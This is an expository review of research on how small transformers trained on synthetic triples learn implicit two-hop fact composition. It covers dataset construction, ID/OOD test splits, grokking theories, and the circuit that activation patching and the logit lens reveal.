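# How transformers trained on synthetic facts learn to compose them

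## Stored facts, hops and the standard synthetic dataset

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of similar layers. They store facts about the world in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2024, several research groups have studied how a transformer answers a question that requires two stored facts. They train small transformers from scratch on made-up facts, ask questions that combine two of those facts, and examine the network's internals to find out how it arrived at its answers.

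*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has stored two facts, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and has to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The prompt doesn't mention Michelle, so to get to 1964 from the two stored facts, the network has to go from Barack to Michelle and then from Michelle to the year. Researchers call each of these lookups a hop, and the whole task two-hop composition. Barack is the head entity, Michelle the bridge entity and 1964 the tail entity (years count as entities here).

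A chatbot can make the task easier by writing down the middle step, Michelle's name, which leaves only one lookup. In implicit composition, the model cannot do this. It has to produce the year in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers. Wang and colleagues care about this case because written-out steps are not available during pretraining, the long first phase in which a large model acquires most of its abilities. They argue that a model unable to compose implicitly ends up storing the same knowledge several times. It needs one entry for Michelle's birth year and another for the birth year of Barack's wife, and correcting one leaves the other wrong.

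### Why the facts are invented

A large commercial model will very likely complete "Barack's wife was born in" correctly, but this is almost no evidence that it combined two facts. Some web page may well give the birth year of Barack's wife in a single sentence, and the model could have memorized that. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sets pretrained models aside because, without control over the training data, nobody can tell multi-step reasoning from prior knowledge or a shortcut.

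Invented facts remove this doubt. The symbol e17 can stand for Barack, r5 for "wife", e402 for Michelle, r9 for "born in" and e1204 for 1964. Each symbol is one token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and has no meaning of its own. The two facts become the triples (e17, r5, e402) and (e402, r9, e1204), each with a subject, a relation and an object. The two-hop question is the string e17 r5 r9, and its correct continuation is e1204. Researchers call each triple an atomic fact. An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts by a rule, as the answer to e17 r5 r9 does.

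The generator draws the objects at random, so regularities in the data don't help in guessing e1204, and a blind guess among the 2,000 entities is right one time in 2,000. A model that reliably answers correctly must therefore have either stored this exact string and its answer from the training data or derived the answer from the two atomic facts. The researchers generated all the training data, so they know whether it contained the string.

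The drawback of this synthetic data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it differs from ordinary language. For example, real names often span several tokens. When they repeated their experiments with two-token names, they got the same pattern, but more slowly.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The string e17 r5 r9 takes up three positions. At each position the network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer revises in turn. Wang and colleagues use a network with eight layers and 768 numbers in each state. It follows the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

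In each layer, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the state at r9 can receive information from the state at r5 but not the reverse. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. After layer 8, the network converts the state at the last position into a ranking over all tokens, and the top token is its answer.

Ye and colleagues point out that, because attention is one-way, the hidden state at r5 cannot depend on what comes after it. The string e17 r5 therefore produces the same hidden state at r5 whether it stands alone, as a question about an atomic fact, or begins the two-hop question e17 r5 r9. This means that training on the atomic fact shapes the state from which the two-hop answer has to start. The second hop has no such overlap, because r9 comes right after e402 in the atomic fact but after r5 in the two-hop question, where e402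 does not appear in the input.

As for where the facts sit, the usual answer is the feed-forward part. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes its computation, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming hidden state, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a key and the matching row of V as its value. The layer scores x against every key and adds up the values in proportion to the scores. A key that responds to "e17 together with r5" can have a value that pushes the state toward e402, and the layer then works as a lookup table. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the feed-forward layer as a module for retrieving knowledge, though only as one interpretation. The survey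 *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) is more guarded. It reports that certain feed-forward neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google, become more active as the model expresses particular facts, but it also concludes that the location of memorized material needs more study.

In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in layer 2 can be looked up only there, and a lookup at layer 6 needs a second copy. Weight sharing avoids this by using the same weights at several depths. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) call this arrangement a looped model, which applies the same four layers twice. Their looped model has 3.4 million weights and does as much computation per token as an eight-layer model with 6.6 million.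 In principle, such a model can store a fact once and look it up on either pass.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly toward zero at every training step, so a weight stays large only while the training data keep pushing it away from zero. If two sets of weights fit the data equally well, weight decay favors the set with smaller weights. Wang and colleagues set its strength to 0.1 in their main experiments.

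### Reading and editing a hidden state

A hidden state is 768 unlabeled numbers. Researchers in this field mostly use two techniques to find out what information these numbers encode.

The logit lens sends a state from an earlier layer through the final step that ranks all the tokens, which normally receives only the state after layer 8. If the input is e17 r5 r9 and the logit lens ranks e402 first for the state at r5 after layer 5, the network must have retrieved the bridge by that layer, because e402 is not in the input.

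*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two families of openly released language models, and that even plausible readings are hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. Being able to read e402 at layer 5 also does not prove that later layers use it.

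Activation patching, also called causal tracing, tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a main question and a donor question, copies one hidden state from the donor run into the main run, lets the remaining layers finish, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the main question is again e17 r5 r9, with bridge e402 and answer e1204. The donor question is e50 r3 r40, with bridge e930, and the invented world also contains the fact (e930, r9, e71). The researcher replaces the layer-5 state at r5 in the main run with the layer-5 state at r3 from the donor run. If the output switches from e1204 to e71, the copied state must have carried e930, and the upper layers must have applied r9 to it. A coincidence is unlikely, because e71 is not the answer to either original question.

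This is the variant that Ye and colleagues use, and they count a success only when the output exactly matches the answer that the inserted bridge implies. Wang and colleagues use a looser criterion. They swap one token of the question for another of the same type, copy the resulting state into the original run, and record how often the top output token changes. That share measures how much the answer depends on the state, but a changed answer does not show what the state contained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, instead insert a state for the same bridge entity from a different atomic fact and check that the answer stays correct. The answer could also stay correct because the network ignores that position, so as a control they overwrite the state with random noise and confirm that accuracy drops.

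### Forty thousand facts

Wang and colleagues wrote the generator that most of the later studies reuse or adapt. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give its standard sizes in full. It starts with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. For each entity it picks 20 different relations at random and connects each one to a randomly chosen entity. The result is a network of 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts. A single rule produces the inferred facts, for all entities h, b, t and all relations r1, r2:

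(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) imply (h, r1, r2, t)

In training, the model is given the subject and relation of an atomic fact and has to predict the object. In a two-hop example, it is given h, r1 and r2 and has to predict t, and the bridge b never appears. Zhang and Chen argue that real language models are trained to predict every token, so a result from answer-only training may not carry over to them.

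Before building any two-hop examples, the generator randomly splits the atomic facts into 38,000 in-distribution (ID) facts (95%) and 2,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) facts (5%). The OOD facts are still in the training data, and the model learns to complete them like any other atomic fact, but the generator never uses them to build training compositions. For example, if "Michelle was born in 1964" were an OOD fact, the model could still complete that sentence. Training compositions might ask for the home town of Barack's wife or the school she went to, but none would use her birth year.

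The training set contains all 40,000 atomic facts and a random sample of the compositions whose two facts are both ID. Ye and colleagues call this sample Train-II. The ratio of its size to the number of ID facts is the inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both chose φ = 7.2, which gives 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 sampled compositions. An average ID fact therefore appears about seven times as a first hop and about seven times as a second.

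Each of the 40,000 facts ends at an entity with 20 outgoing facts, so there are 800,000 possible two-hop chains. About 722,000 of them use ID facts for both hops, and Train-II covers roughly 38% of those. The ratio cannot go much above 19 in this dataset, because each ID fact can be followed by 19 ID facts on average.

Ye and colleagues concede that a 95% share of ID facts and seven compositions per fact may look biased. They defend the choice by supposing that real training text is similar, with most facts richly connected to others and only a minority isolated. This is plausible, but they do not support it with counts from any corpus.

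### Four kinds of test question

Each of the two hops can be ID or OOD, so there are four kinds of unseen question. Ye and colleagues name each kind with two letters, the first for the first-hop fact and the second for the second-hop fact. Four atomic facts that share the bridge e402 are enough to illustrate all four kinds. In this example, (e17, r5, e402) and (e402, r9, e1204) are ID facts, and (e63, r8, e402) and (e402, r31, e77) are OOD facts.

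| Test set | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | (e17, r5, e402), ID | (e402, r9, e1204), ID | e17 r5 r9 | e1204 |
| Test-OI | (e63, r8, e402), OOD | (e402, r9, e1204), ID | e63 r8 r9 | e1204 |
| Test-IO | (e17, r5, e402), ID | (e402, r31, e77), OOD | e17 r5 r31 | e77 |
| Test-OO | (e63, r8, e402), OOD | (e402, r31, e77), OOD | e63 r8 r31 | e77 |

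In the Test-II question, both facts appeared in training compositions, but never together. The model may have trained on e17 r5 r14, and on some other route to e402 followed by r9, while the generator held back e17 r5 r9. A correct answer therefore means that the model has done more than store its training examples. In the Test-OI question, the first fact appeared in training only in isolation, but the second was used in training compositions. In the Test-IO question, training compositions used the first fact, which leads from e17 to e402, but never the second, the r31 of e402. In the Test-OO question, neither fact was used in a training composition. In all four cases the model can complete each atomic fact on its own, so a wrong answer is a failure to combine them.

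Ye and colleagues list 3,000 questions for each test set. Zhang and colleagues list 3,000 for three of the sets but only 1,987 for Test-OO, which is about what we should expect. An entity has on average one OOD fact among its 20, so the 2,000 OOD facts form only about 2,000 chains in which both hops are OOD. A Test-OO set of 3,000 questions would have to contain repeats.

Papers define OOD scores differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues test only the pure cases, so their OOD accuracy is accuracy on Test-OO and doesn't cover the mixed sets. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, also test compositions of OOD facts, but mostly in a smaller, denser world of 200 entities and 20 relations, where every entity has every relation. Other studies split the entities instead of the facts. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) assigns 90% of the entities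 to the ID side and builds its OOD questions entirely from the rest. Zhang and Chen use two separate networks of 500 entities each, with 50 relations in common; training includes the atomic facts of both, but compositions from only one. Under a split by entity, an OOD entity is never a bridge in training, whereas under the standard split, e402 can be the bridge in many training compositions even though one of its facts is OOD.

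## Before 2024: composition failures and theories of delayed generalization

Wang and colleagues built their generator to answer a question that two separate lines of research had left open. In one, researchers had found evidence that language models often fail to combine facts they can recall individually. In the other, researchers had studied small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to get unseen examples right.

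### Models that can recall both facts

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) used synthetic data to control which facts appeared in a language model's training. Their models seemed to learn some rules of inference but struggled with two-hop reasoning, an early sign of the failure to compose facts.

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap as a measure of this failure. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, such as the capital of the country where a certain singer was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples for which a model answers both single-hop questions correctly and the combined question incorrectly. If a model gets both single-hop questions right in 60 cases out of 100, and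 the combined question right in 35 of those 60, the other 25 make up the gap. The remaining 40 cases don't count toward it, since the model may lack at least one of the facts it needs.

Press and colleagues found that larger models improved faster on the single-hop questions than on the combined ones, so the gap did not shrink with scale. The true failure rate may have been higher than the measured gap, because the models could have memorized some combined answers from web text. In 2025, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* tested newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and still found the gap.

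Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the memorization problem by writing biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained a GPT-2-style model on several differently worded versions of each biography, after which it could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions that require a small operation on a known fact, and tested it on people whose biographies it had seen but about whom it had never answered such questions.

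The results were poor. The model needed training questions about 10,000 people to reach 76% accuracy at deciding whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, where guessing gives 50%. A harder task asked which of two people had studied the higher-ranked major, using an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. After training on 50,000 people, the model scored 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A revised version of the paper added larger runs, in which even 2.5 million training samples barely helped. When the model first wrote out the two majors, its accuracy rose to more than 99%. So it knew the facts and could learn the ranking, but it could not combine them in a single pass.

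GPT-4 had a similar weakness. Allen-Zhu and Li asked it to compare the birth dates of celebrities whose dates it could state correctly 99% of the time. Its comparisons were correct 71% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and only 52% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that these limits may be inherent to generative language models. I doubt that their experiments are strong evidence for this, partly because accuracy on the month task climbed steadily as they added training questions, to 95% with 50,000 people. They also introduced the comparison questions only after pretraining had stored the facts, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model learns facts and their combinations together.

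In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) examined models' hidden states instead of scoring their answers. They ran three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they replaced a different song title, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether the hidden state at the end of the singer's description now gave "Stevie Wonder" a higher score. To test the second hop, they shifted that hidden state in the direction that raises this score and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

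Either test would succeed half the time by chance. At the best layer, the first-hop test succeeded in 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion weights, 72% for 13 billion and 78% for 70 billion. The second-hop figures were 64%, 65% and 61%. The two rates are fairly close in the smallest model, and they differ more in the largest mostly because the first-hop rate rises with scale while the second-hop rate does not. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why the compositionality gap does not shrink.

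The results also varied widely by type of question. For some types, such as the president of the country with a given anthem, there were signs of both hops in most prompts, and for others there were almost none. Yang and colleagues tested one possible pathway at one layer at a time, so they say their figures may be a lower bound.

### Generalization long after memorization

The second line of research began with arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on tables of equations such as a ÷ b = c, calculated modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on a random part of each table and tested it on the rest.

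Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved for 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by about a million. Power and colleagues called this grokking. It surprised people because a network that already fits its training data seems to have nothing left to learn.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also trained on a table for combining permutations of five objects. When the training share was around 25 to 30% of that table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose nearly together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalize as it did with most other changes to the training. On some operations,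 it never generalized before training ended, even with 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums a + b modulo 113. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles. In the last step, it scored every candidate answer c by a sum of waves of the form

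cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

for five values of the whole number k. Every wave peaks when c equals a + b modulo 113, and at other values of c the waves largely cancel out. For 100 + 50, they all peak at 37.

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them throughout training. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set, the network memorized the training examples without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, although accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterward, while weight decay removed the memorized answers. The general solution had therefore formed gradually, well before it showed in test accuracy. But the measurement requires knowing the finished algorithm, and Nanda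 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Circuit efficiency

Why would a network abandon a solution that already works? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the two terms that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction error + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ for their norm, or overall size, and α for the strength of weight decay. The prediction error keeps falling as the network gives the correct answer a higher score, even after that answer ranks first, so reducing the error pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. If the network contains two circuits, internal pathways that each produce the right answer, the one that gives that answer a higher score for the same weight norm has the advantage. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

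They suppose that a memorizing circuit, which stores each answer separately, forms quickly, and that a generalizing circuit, which computes the answer, forms slowly but is more efficient. Training then gradually shifts the network from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. In a simplified simulation, the delay before generalization disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and the network never generalized when the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

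Dataset size matters because the memorizing circuit must store each new example, and needs larger weights to keep its scores as high as before. The generalizing circuit already gets the new example right and needs no change. With very few examples, memorizing should need smaller weights than generalizing to reach the same scores. At some larger, critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

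Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. The weight norm these networks needed for a given score did grow with dataset size, while it stayed flat for networks that had generalized.

They also took a network with perfect test accuracy and continued training it on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. This is their most convincing result. The network had already found the general solution and saw no new or conflicting examples, so the difficulty of finding that solution would not explain why the network lost it. The theory also predicts that some networks near the critical size should settle at middling accuracy, but the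 evidence for this is weaker, with at least 6 of 200 runs clearly doing so.

Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, while grokking can happen without it. Power and colleagues' best-known run, on the division table, used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that training without weight decay also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly. They don't explain why generalizing circuits form more slowly.

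### Critical data size

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, focus on the threshold itself. They define the critical data size as the smallest number of training examples n with which a model fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy ε:

critical data size = min { n : expected test accuracy with n examples ≥ ε }

They expect a model only to memorize when its dataset is well below the critical size, to memorize first and generalize late near that size, and to do both together well above it. On addition modulo 113, their networks memorized the training sums within about 500 steps regardless of dataset size. Generalization took about 3,500 steps near the critical size and about 500 with more data.

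They then looked for the same pattern in real text by training small transformers to tell positive from negative film reviews. To get a delay at all, they started the networks with weights ten times the usual size, adapting a method that *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had used to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. Test accuracy then stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps before it jumped to 87%. The threshold was much less sharp than in arithmetic, however. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%.

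The critical dataset size may depend on the size of the model and the length of training. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models need more data to generalize, whereas *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that smaller models need more. With 1,500 sums, Zhu and colleagues' networks did not reach 50% accuracy, but Varma and colleagues, who continued some runs for millions of epochs, put the critical size for the same task somewhat below 1,500.

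### What the theories predicted for stored facts

For arithmetic, the two theories make nearly the same prediction about dataset size. The network generalizes instead of only memorizing when the dataset is larger than a threshold size, and the delay shrinks as more data is added. The theories differ on why. Under the critical-data-size hypothesis, the number of examples itself determines whether the network generalizes. Under circuit efficiency, more examples help only to the extent that they make memorizing less efficient relative to generalizing.

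A table of sums cannot separate the two, because every added sum follows from the same rule, but a dataset of invented facts can. A researcher can enlarge its training set by adding more compositions of existing facts or by adding new entities, whose atomic facts are random and have to be stored by any circuit. Wang and colleagues varied these two additions separately.

In early 2024 nobody knew whether a transformer could learn to compose stored facts, even with ideal data and unlimited training. Studies of large models could not control the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the facts but added the questions only after the model had trained on the facts. Work on grokking had shown that a network can seem only to memorize for a hundred thousand steps and then generalize, so longer training might have fixed any of the observed failures to compose. Wang and colleagues first asked whether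 more data and computation could teach a transformer to compose facts or whether its design prevented this.

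## 2024: the two-stage circuit for composing facts

More training was enough for ID facts, but it had to continue long after the network had fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues trained their eight-layer network on the standard dataset with φ = 7.2 (313,600 examples). They used AdamW, a common training algorithm with built-in weight decay, and updated the weights after every 512 examples, so one pass through the data took a little over 600 steps.

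After about 14,000 steps, or 23 passes through the training data, the network completed more than 99% of both the atomic facts and the training compositions correctly. Until then, its accuracy on unseen compositions of ID facts (Test-II) had never exceeded 9.2%. For roughly nine in ten of these questions, it had learned both facts but could not combine them. This is the same compositionality gap, in a model whose training data the researchers knew completely. An accuracy of 9.2% is far above chance, which suggests that the network could already compose a few facts, but Wang and colleagues do not investigate these early successes.

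Wang and colleagues kept training on the same examples, and accuracy on Test-II kept rising. It came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, or 1,100 passes through the training data. That was about 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit the data. Had they stopped earlier, they would probably have concluded that the network could only memorize. Power and colleagues had seen this delayed generalization, called grokking, in arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues found it in a task that requires stored facts. The delay depends on φ and nearly disappears with enough compositions per fact.

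Accuracy on Test-OO, where neither fact had appeared in a training composition, stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps without improvement. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment at the same φ with 4,096 examples per step for 3.5 million steps. Their network processed about 14 times as many examples, but its accuracy on Test-OO stayed near chance.

The exact step counts are somewhat uncertain. Wang, Yue and colleagues report no error bars in the NeurIPS 2024 version of *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* and acknowledge that they did not extensively repeat their runs, though they say randomness made little difference in preliminary checks. The order of events is more certain, because Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained their own networks and also saw memorization first, generalization to Test-II much later, and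 no generalization to Test-OO.

### Following the computation

A network may answer the same training composition correctly at step 14,000 and at step 700,000 but compute the answer differently. To check this, Wang and colleagues examined copies of the network saved at different points in training, using 300 randomly chosen training compositions and a somewhat richer training set (φ = 9.0). The network answers training compositions correctly throughout grokking, so each test starts from a correct answer, even in copies that still fail on unseen questions.

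They used both the logit lens and activation patching. In "Barack's wife was born in", the positions h, r1 and r2 hold "Barack", "wife" and "born in". Suppose that the researchers want to patch the state at r1 after layer 5, which Wang and colleagues write as S[5, r1]. The test has three steps:

1. In the normal run, the network processes the question and answers 1964. The researchers record all its hidden states.
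2. In the perturbed run, they replace the token at the position they are testing with a random token of the same type, chosen so that the answer changes. They might replace "wife" with "mother", so that the network answers 1942. They record the hidden states again.
3. In the intervention, they run the original question once more but overwrite S[5, r1] with its value from the perturbed run. The remaining layers finish the computation, and the researchers check whether the top answer is still 1964.

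Earlier studies often added random noise to the input. Wang and colleagues swap tokens instead, because noise can produce inputs unlike anything in the network's training.

They repeat the test for all 300 questions and define the causal strength of a state as

causal strength = (questions whose top answer changes) / (all questions)

If overwriting S[5, r1] changes the answer to 240 of the 300 questions, its causal strength is 0.8. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of every state in layers 1 to 7 at all three positions, 21 in total. With 300 questions the standard error is at most about 0.03, so sampling error cannot explain a large change in strength between two copies of the network.

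### The circuit, state by state

To describe the finished network, Wang and colleagues reduced this grid to three depths. Layer 0 is the input before any processing, when each state depends only on its own token. Layer 5 is where the first hop is complete, and layer 8 is the output. Three depths and three positions make nine states, and six of them remain in the circuit. For the example question, these six states contain the following:

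| After layer | Position h | Position r1 | Position r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Barack | wife | born in |
| 5 | (not needed) | Michelle | born in |
| 8 | (not needed) | (not needed) | 1964 |

In layers 1 to 5, the network combines "Barack" and "wife" at the r1 position and retrieves the bridge entity, Michelle. Meanwhile, the r2 position still holds "born in", which Wang and colleagues describe as a delay in processing r2. The delay makes sense because the network has to retrieve Michelle before it can look up her birth year.

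Layers 6 to 8 perform the second hop. They combine Michelle, from the r1 position, with "born in" and retrieve 1964 at the r2 position.

Wang and colleagues left out the other three states. The network's answer is computed from the r2 position after layer 8, so the states at h and r1 after that layer come too late to influence it. They left out the state at h after layer 5 because overwriting it in the finished network had little effect. By that layer, the r1 position already has the necessary information from Barack.

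They also found that changing the head entity or the first relation in the input does not affect S[5, r2] in the finished network. The r2 position must therefore receive all its information about Barack and his wife during the last three layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this last point by blocking attention from the r2 position to the r1 position in three consecutive layers at a time, instead of overwriting states. Blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop accuracy, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that the bridge entity reaches r2 in the last three layers. Their logit lens readings are consistent with this, since at the r2 position the probability of the relation token starts to fall at layer 6 and that of the answer starts to rise.

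Ye and colleagues found the bridge in the same region of their eight-layer network. Their stricter form of patching succeeded mainly at r1 in the middle layers. Three groups have therefore located the first hop in roughly the same place, although all three used nearly the same architecture and data generator.

The circuit can use "Michelle was born in 1964" as a second hop only if the upper layers hold a second copy of that fact. Wang and colleagues attribute the zero accuracy on Test-OO to the lack of such a copy for OOD facts.

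### What changes during grokking

Wang and colleagues say grokking starts when accuracy on the training data stops improving. They compare the network at that point with later checkpoints.

The first comparison measures how highly the correct bridge entity ranks in the logit lens ranking of S[5, r1]. The score is one divided by that rank, averaged over all questions, so it would be 1 if the bridge always ranked first and 0.1 if it always ranked tenth. The score was high at the start of grokking and stayed high. The state at "wife" after layer 5 already contained Michelle when the network still failed on nearly all unseen compositions.

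Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the network completes the atomic fact "Barack's wife is Michelle" from this same state. A network that has learned its atomic facts will therefore tend to have the bridge there even if it never answers a two-hop question. The logit lens result shows that the first lookup works, but the network could have learned that lookup entirely from the atomic facts.

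The bridge's effect on the answer did grow. At the start of grokking, overwriting S[5, r1] rarely changed the answer, and Wang and colleagues call the connection very weak. The connection strengthened smoothly as training continued and was strong by the end, when the upper layers had learned to use an entity that had been available to them throughout.

The state at r2 also changed during grokking. The score for "born in" at S[5, r2] rose substantially, so the relation became easier to read there. A plausible reason is that the lower layers at first began turning the r2 state into a memorized answer, and later left the relation intact until the bridge arrived. Wang and colleagues conclude from both changes that the network gradually forms the second hop in its upper layers during grokking.

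An early checkpoint of Zhang and colleagues' network fits this account. After 3,000 steps, the logit lens already showed a significant probability for the correct answer, although the bridge was not yet clearly present. After 100,000 steps, when the network had begun to generalize to Test-II, the logit lens readings resembled those of the finished network.

Wang and colleagues found the bridge throughout grokking, but Zhang and colleagues did not find it clearly in their early copy. This may be partly because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues report probabilities, and a token can rank first among more than 2,000 candidates while its probability is still low. The copies also come from different points in two runs with different configurations.

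### What the network does before it generalizes

If the second hop forms late, the network must answer its training compositions some other way before then. Wang and colleagues think it is very likely mostly memorizing them, by associating the whole string "Barack, wife, born in" with 1964 without using the bridge.

The patching results support this. Anything that layers 6 to 8 read from the r1 position comes from S[5, r1]. Replacing its value for "wife" with its value for "mother" rarely changed the answer, so by layer 5 the r2 position must already have had enough information to produce 1964. The network also failed on nearly all unseen compositions, as we would expect if it had stored each answer separately.

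However, this evidence mostly concerns a route that the network does not use. Wang and colleagues trace the generalizing circuit in detail but do not identify the layers or weights that hold the memorized answers.

Causal strength is also a coarse measure, because it counts only changes in the top answer. Suppose that early in grokking the second hop already adds a little to the score of 1964, but memorization adds much more. Overwriting the bridge would lower that score but leave 1964 in first place, so the test would miss the effect. Nanda and colleagues had found this kind of hidden progress in modular addition. The generalizing circuit may therefore have begun to form even though the measured connection was very weak at the start of grokking, and the 9.2% accuracy on unseen questions suggests that it had.

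Replacing "wife" with "mother" also changes the relation and the bridge together. A changed answer could therefore mean that the upper layers use Michelle, or that they use the combination "Barack's wife" as a key to a stored answer without ever identifying her. Ye and colleagues object more generally that the network may not use a bridge just because the logit lens can read it. I think near-perfect accuracy on unseen questions largely settles this for the finished network. No stored answer exists for an unseen combination of "Barack's wife" and "born in", so the upper layers must be using something that "Barack's wife" shares with other descriptions of the same person. Accuracy can't settle the question for the memorizing stage.

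The choice of test questions adds to the problem, because a training composition has the same correct answer whether the network recalls it or derives it, so the answer alone can't show which it did. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses a cleaner design with two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In a small share of the training questions, a random person replaces the correct answer, and the network can fit these wrong answers only by memorizing them. Researchers can then compare its computation on these questions with its computation on unseen questions with correct answers, where memorization cannot help. The wrong answers must be fairly rare, because generalization eventually collapses when there are too many.

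*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes small transformers that never leave the memorizing stage. Their training rewarded memorizing two-hop answers at the expense of learning single facts. They learned little about the single facts beyond which answers were possible, and they did not generalize to any held-out question.

The researchers hypothesize that the networks got stuck because they had used up their limited capacity on two-hop answers. Learning the atomic facts, which composition requires, would then have meant getting some of the memorized answers wrong. If this is right, memorizing is not always a step toward composing. By contrast, the networks that Wang and colleagues trained had already learned more than 99% of the atomic facts by the time grokking started.

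### Larger models and two-token names

The main network is tiny by current standards, and each of its entities is a single token. Wang and colleagues checked whether the network's small size or the single-token entities explained the results.

For the first check, they trained two larger networks, one with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, and the other with 36 layers and 1,280 numbers. They compared these with the eight-layer network at φ = 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0. The larger networks needed fewer steps to learn but otherwise behaved the same way, and none of the networks generalized to OOD facts.

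This check covers only the early part of training. The curves in the NeurIPS version by Wang and colleagues end at about 30,000 steps, or about 22,500 for φ = 5.4. That is enough for φ = 18.0, where even the eight-layer network reached 96.7% on unseen ID compositions before it had finished fitting its training data. But at φ = 7.2, the eight-layer network needed about 700,000 steps to approach 100%, and lower ratios are slower still. The curves for φ = 5.4 therefore can't show how much a larger network would shorten the full delay. Wang and colleagues also did not repeat the circuit analysis on the larger networks, so it is unclear where the boundary between the two hops would fall with 24 or 36 layers.

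For the second check, Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first name and a last name, each a separate token. The sets of first and last names were equally large, and every entity got a unique pair. With 50 first names for 2,000 entities, 40 entities share each first name. They call this number the token multiplicity. They tried values of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 40 at φ = 12.6, in runs of up to 1.4 million steps.

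The more entities shared a name, the later the network generalized. It still generalized to unseen ID compositions in every case, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues expected some delay, because a smaller vocabulary makes the network effectively smaller. Each name token has its own 768 input weights, so raising the multiplicity from 1 to 40 cuts the number of name tokens from 4,000 to 100 and the number of these weights from about 3 million to about 77,000.

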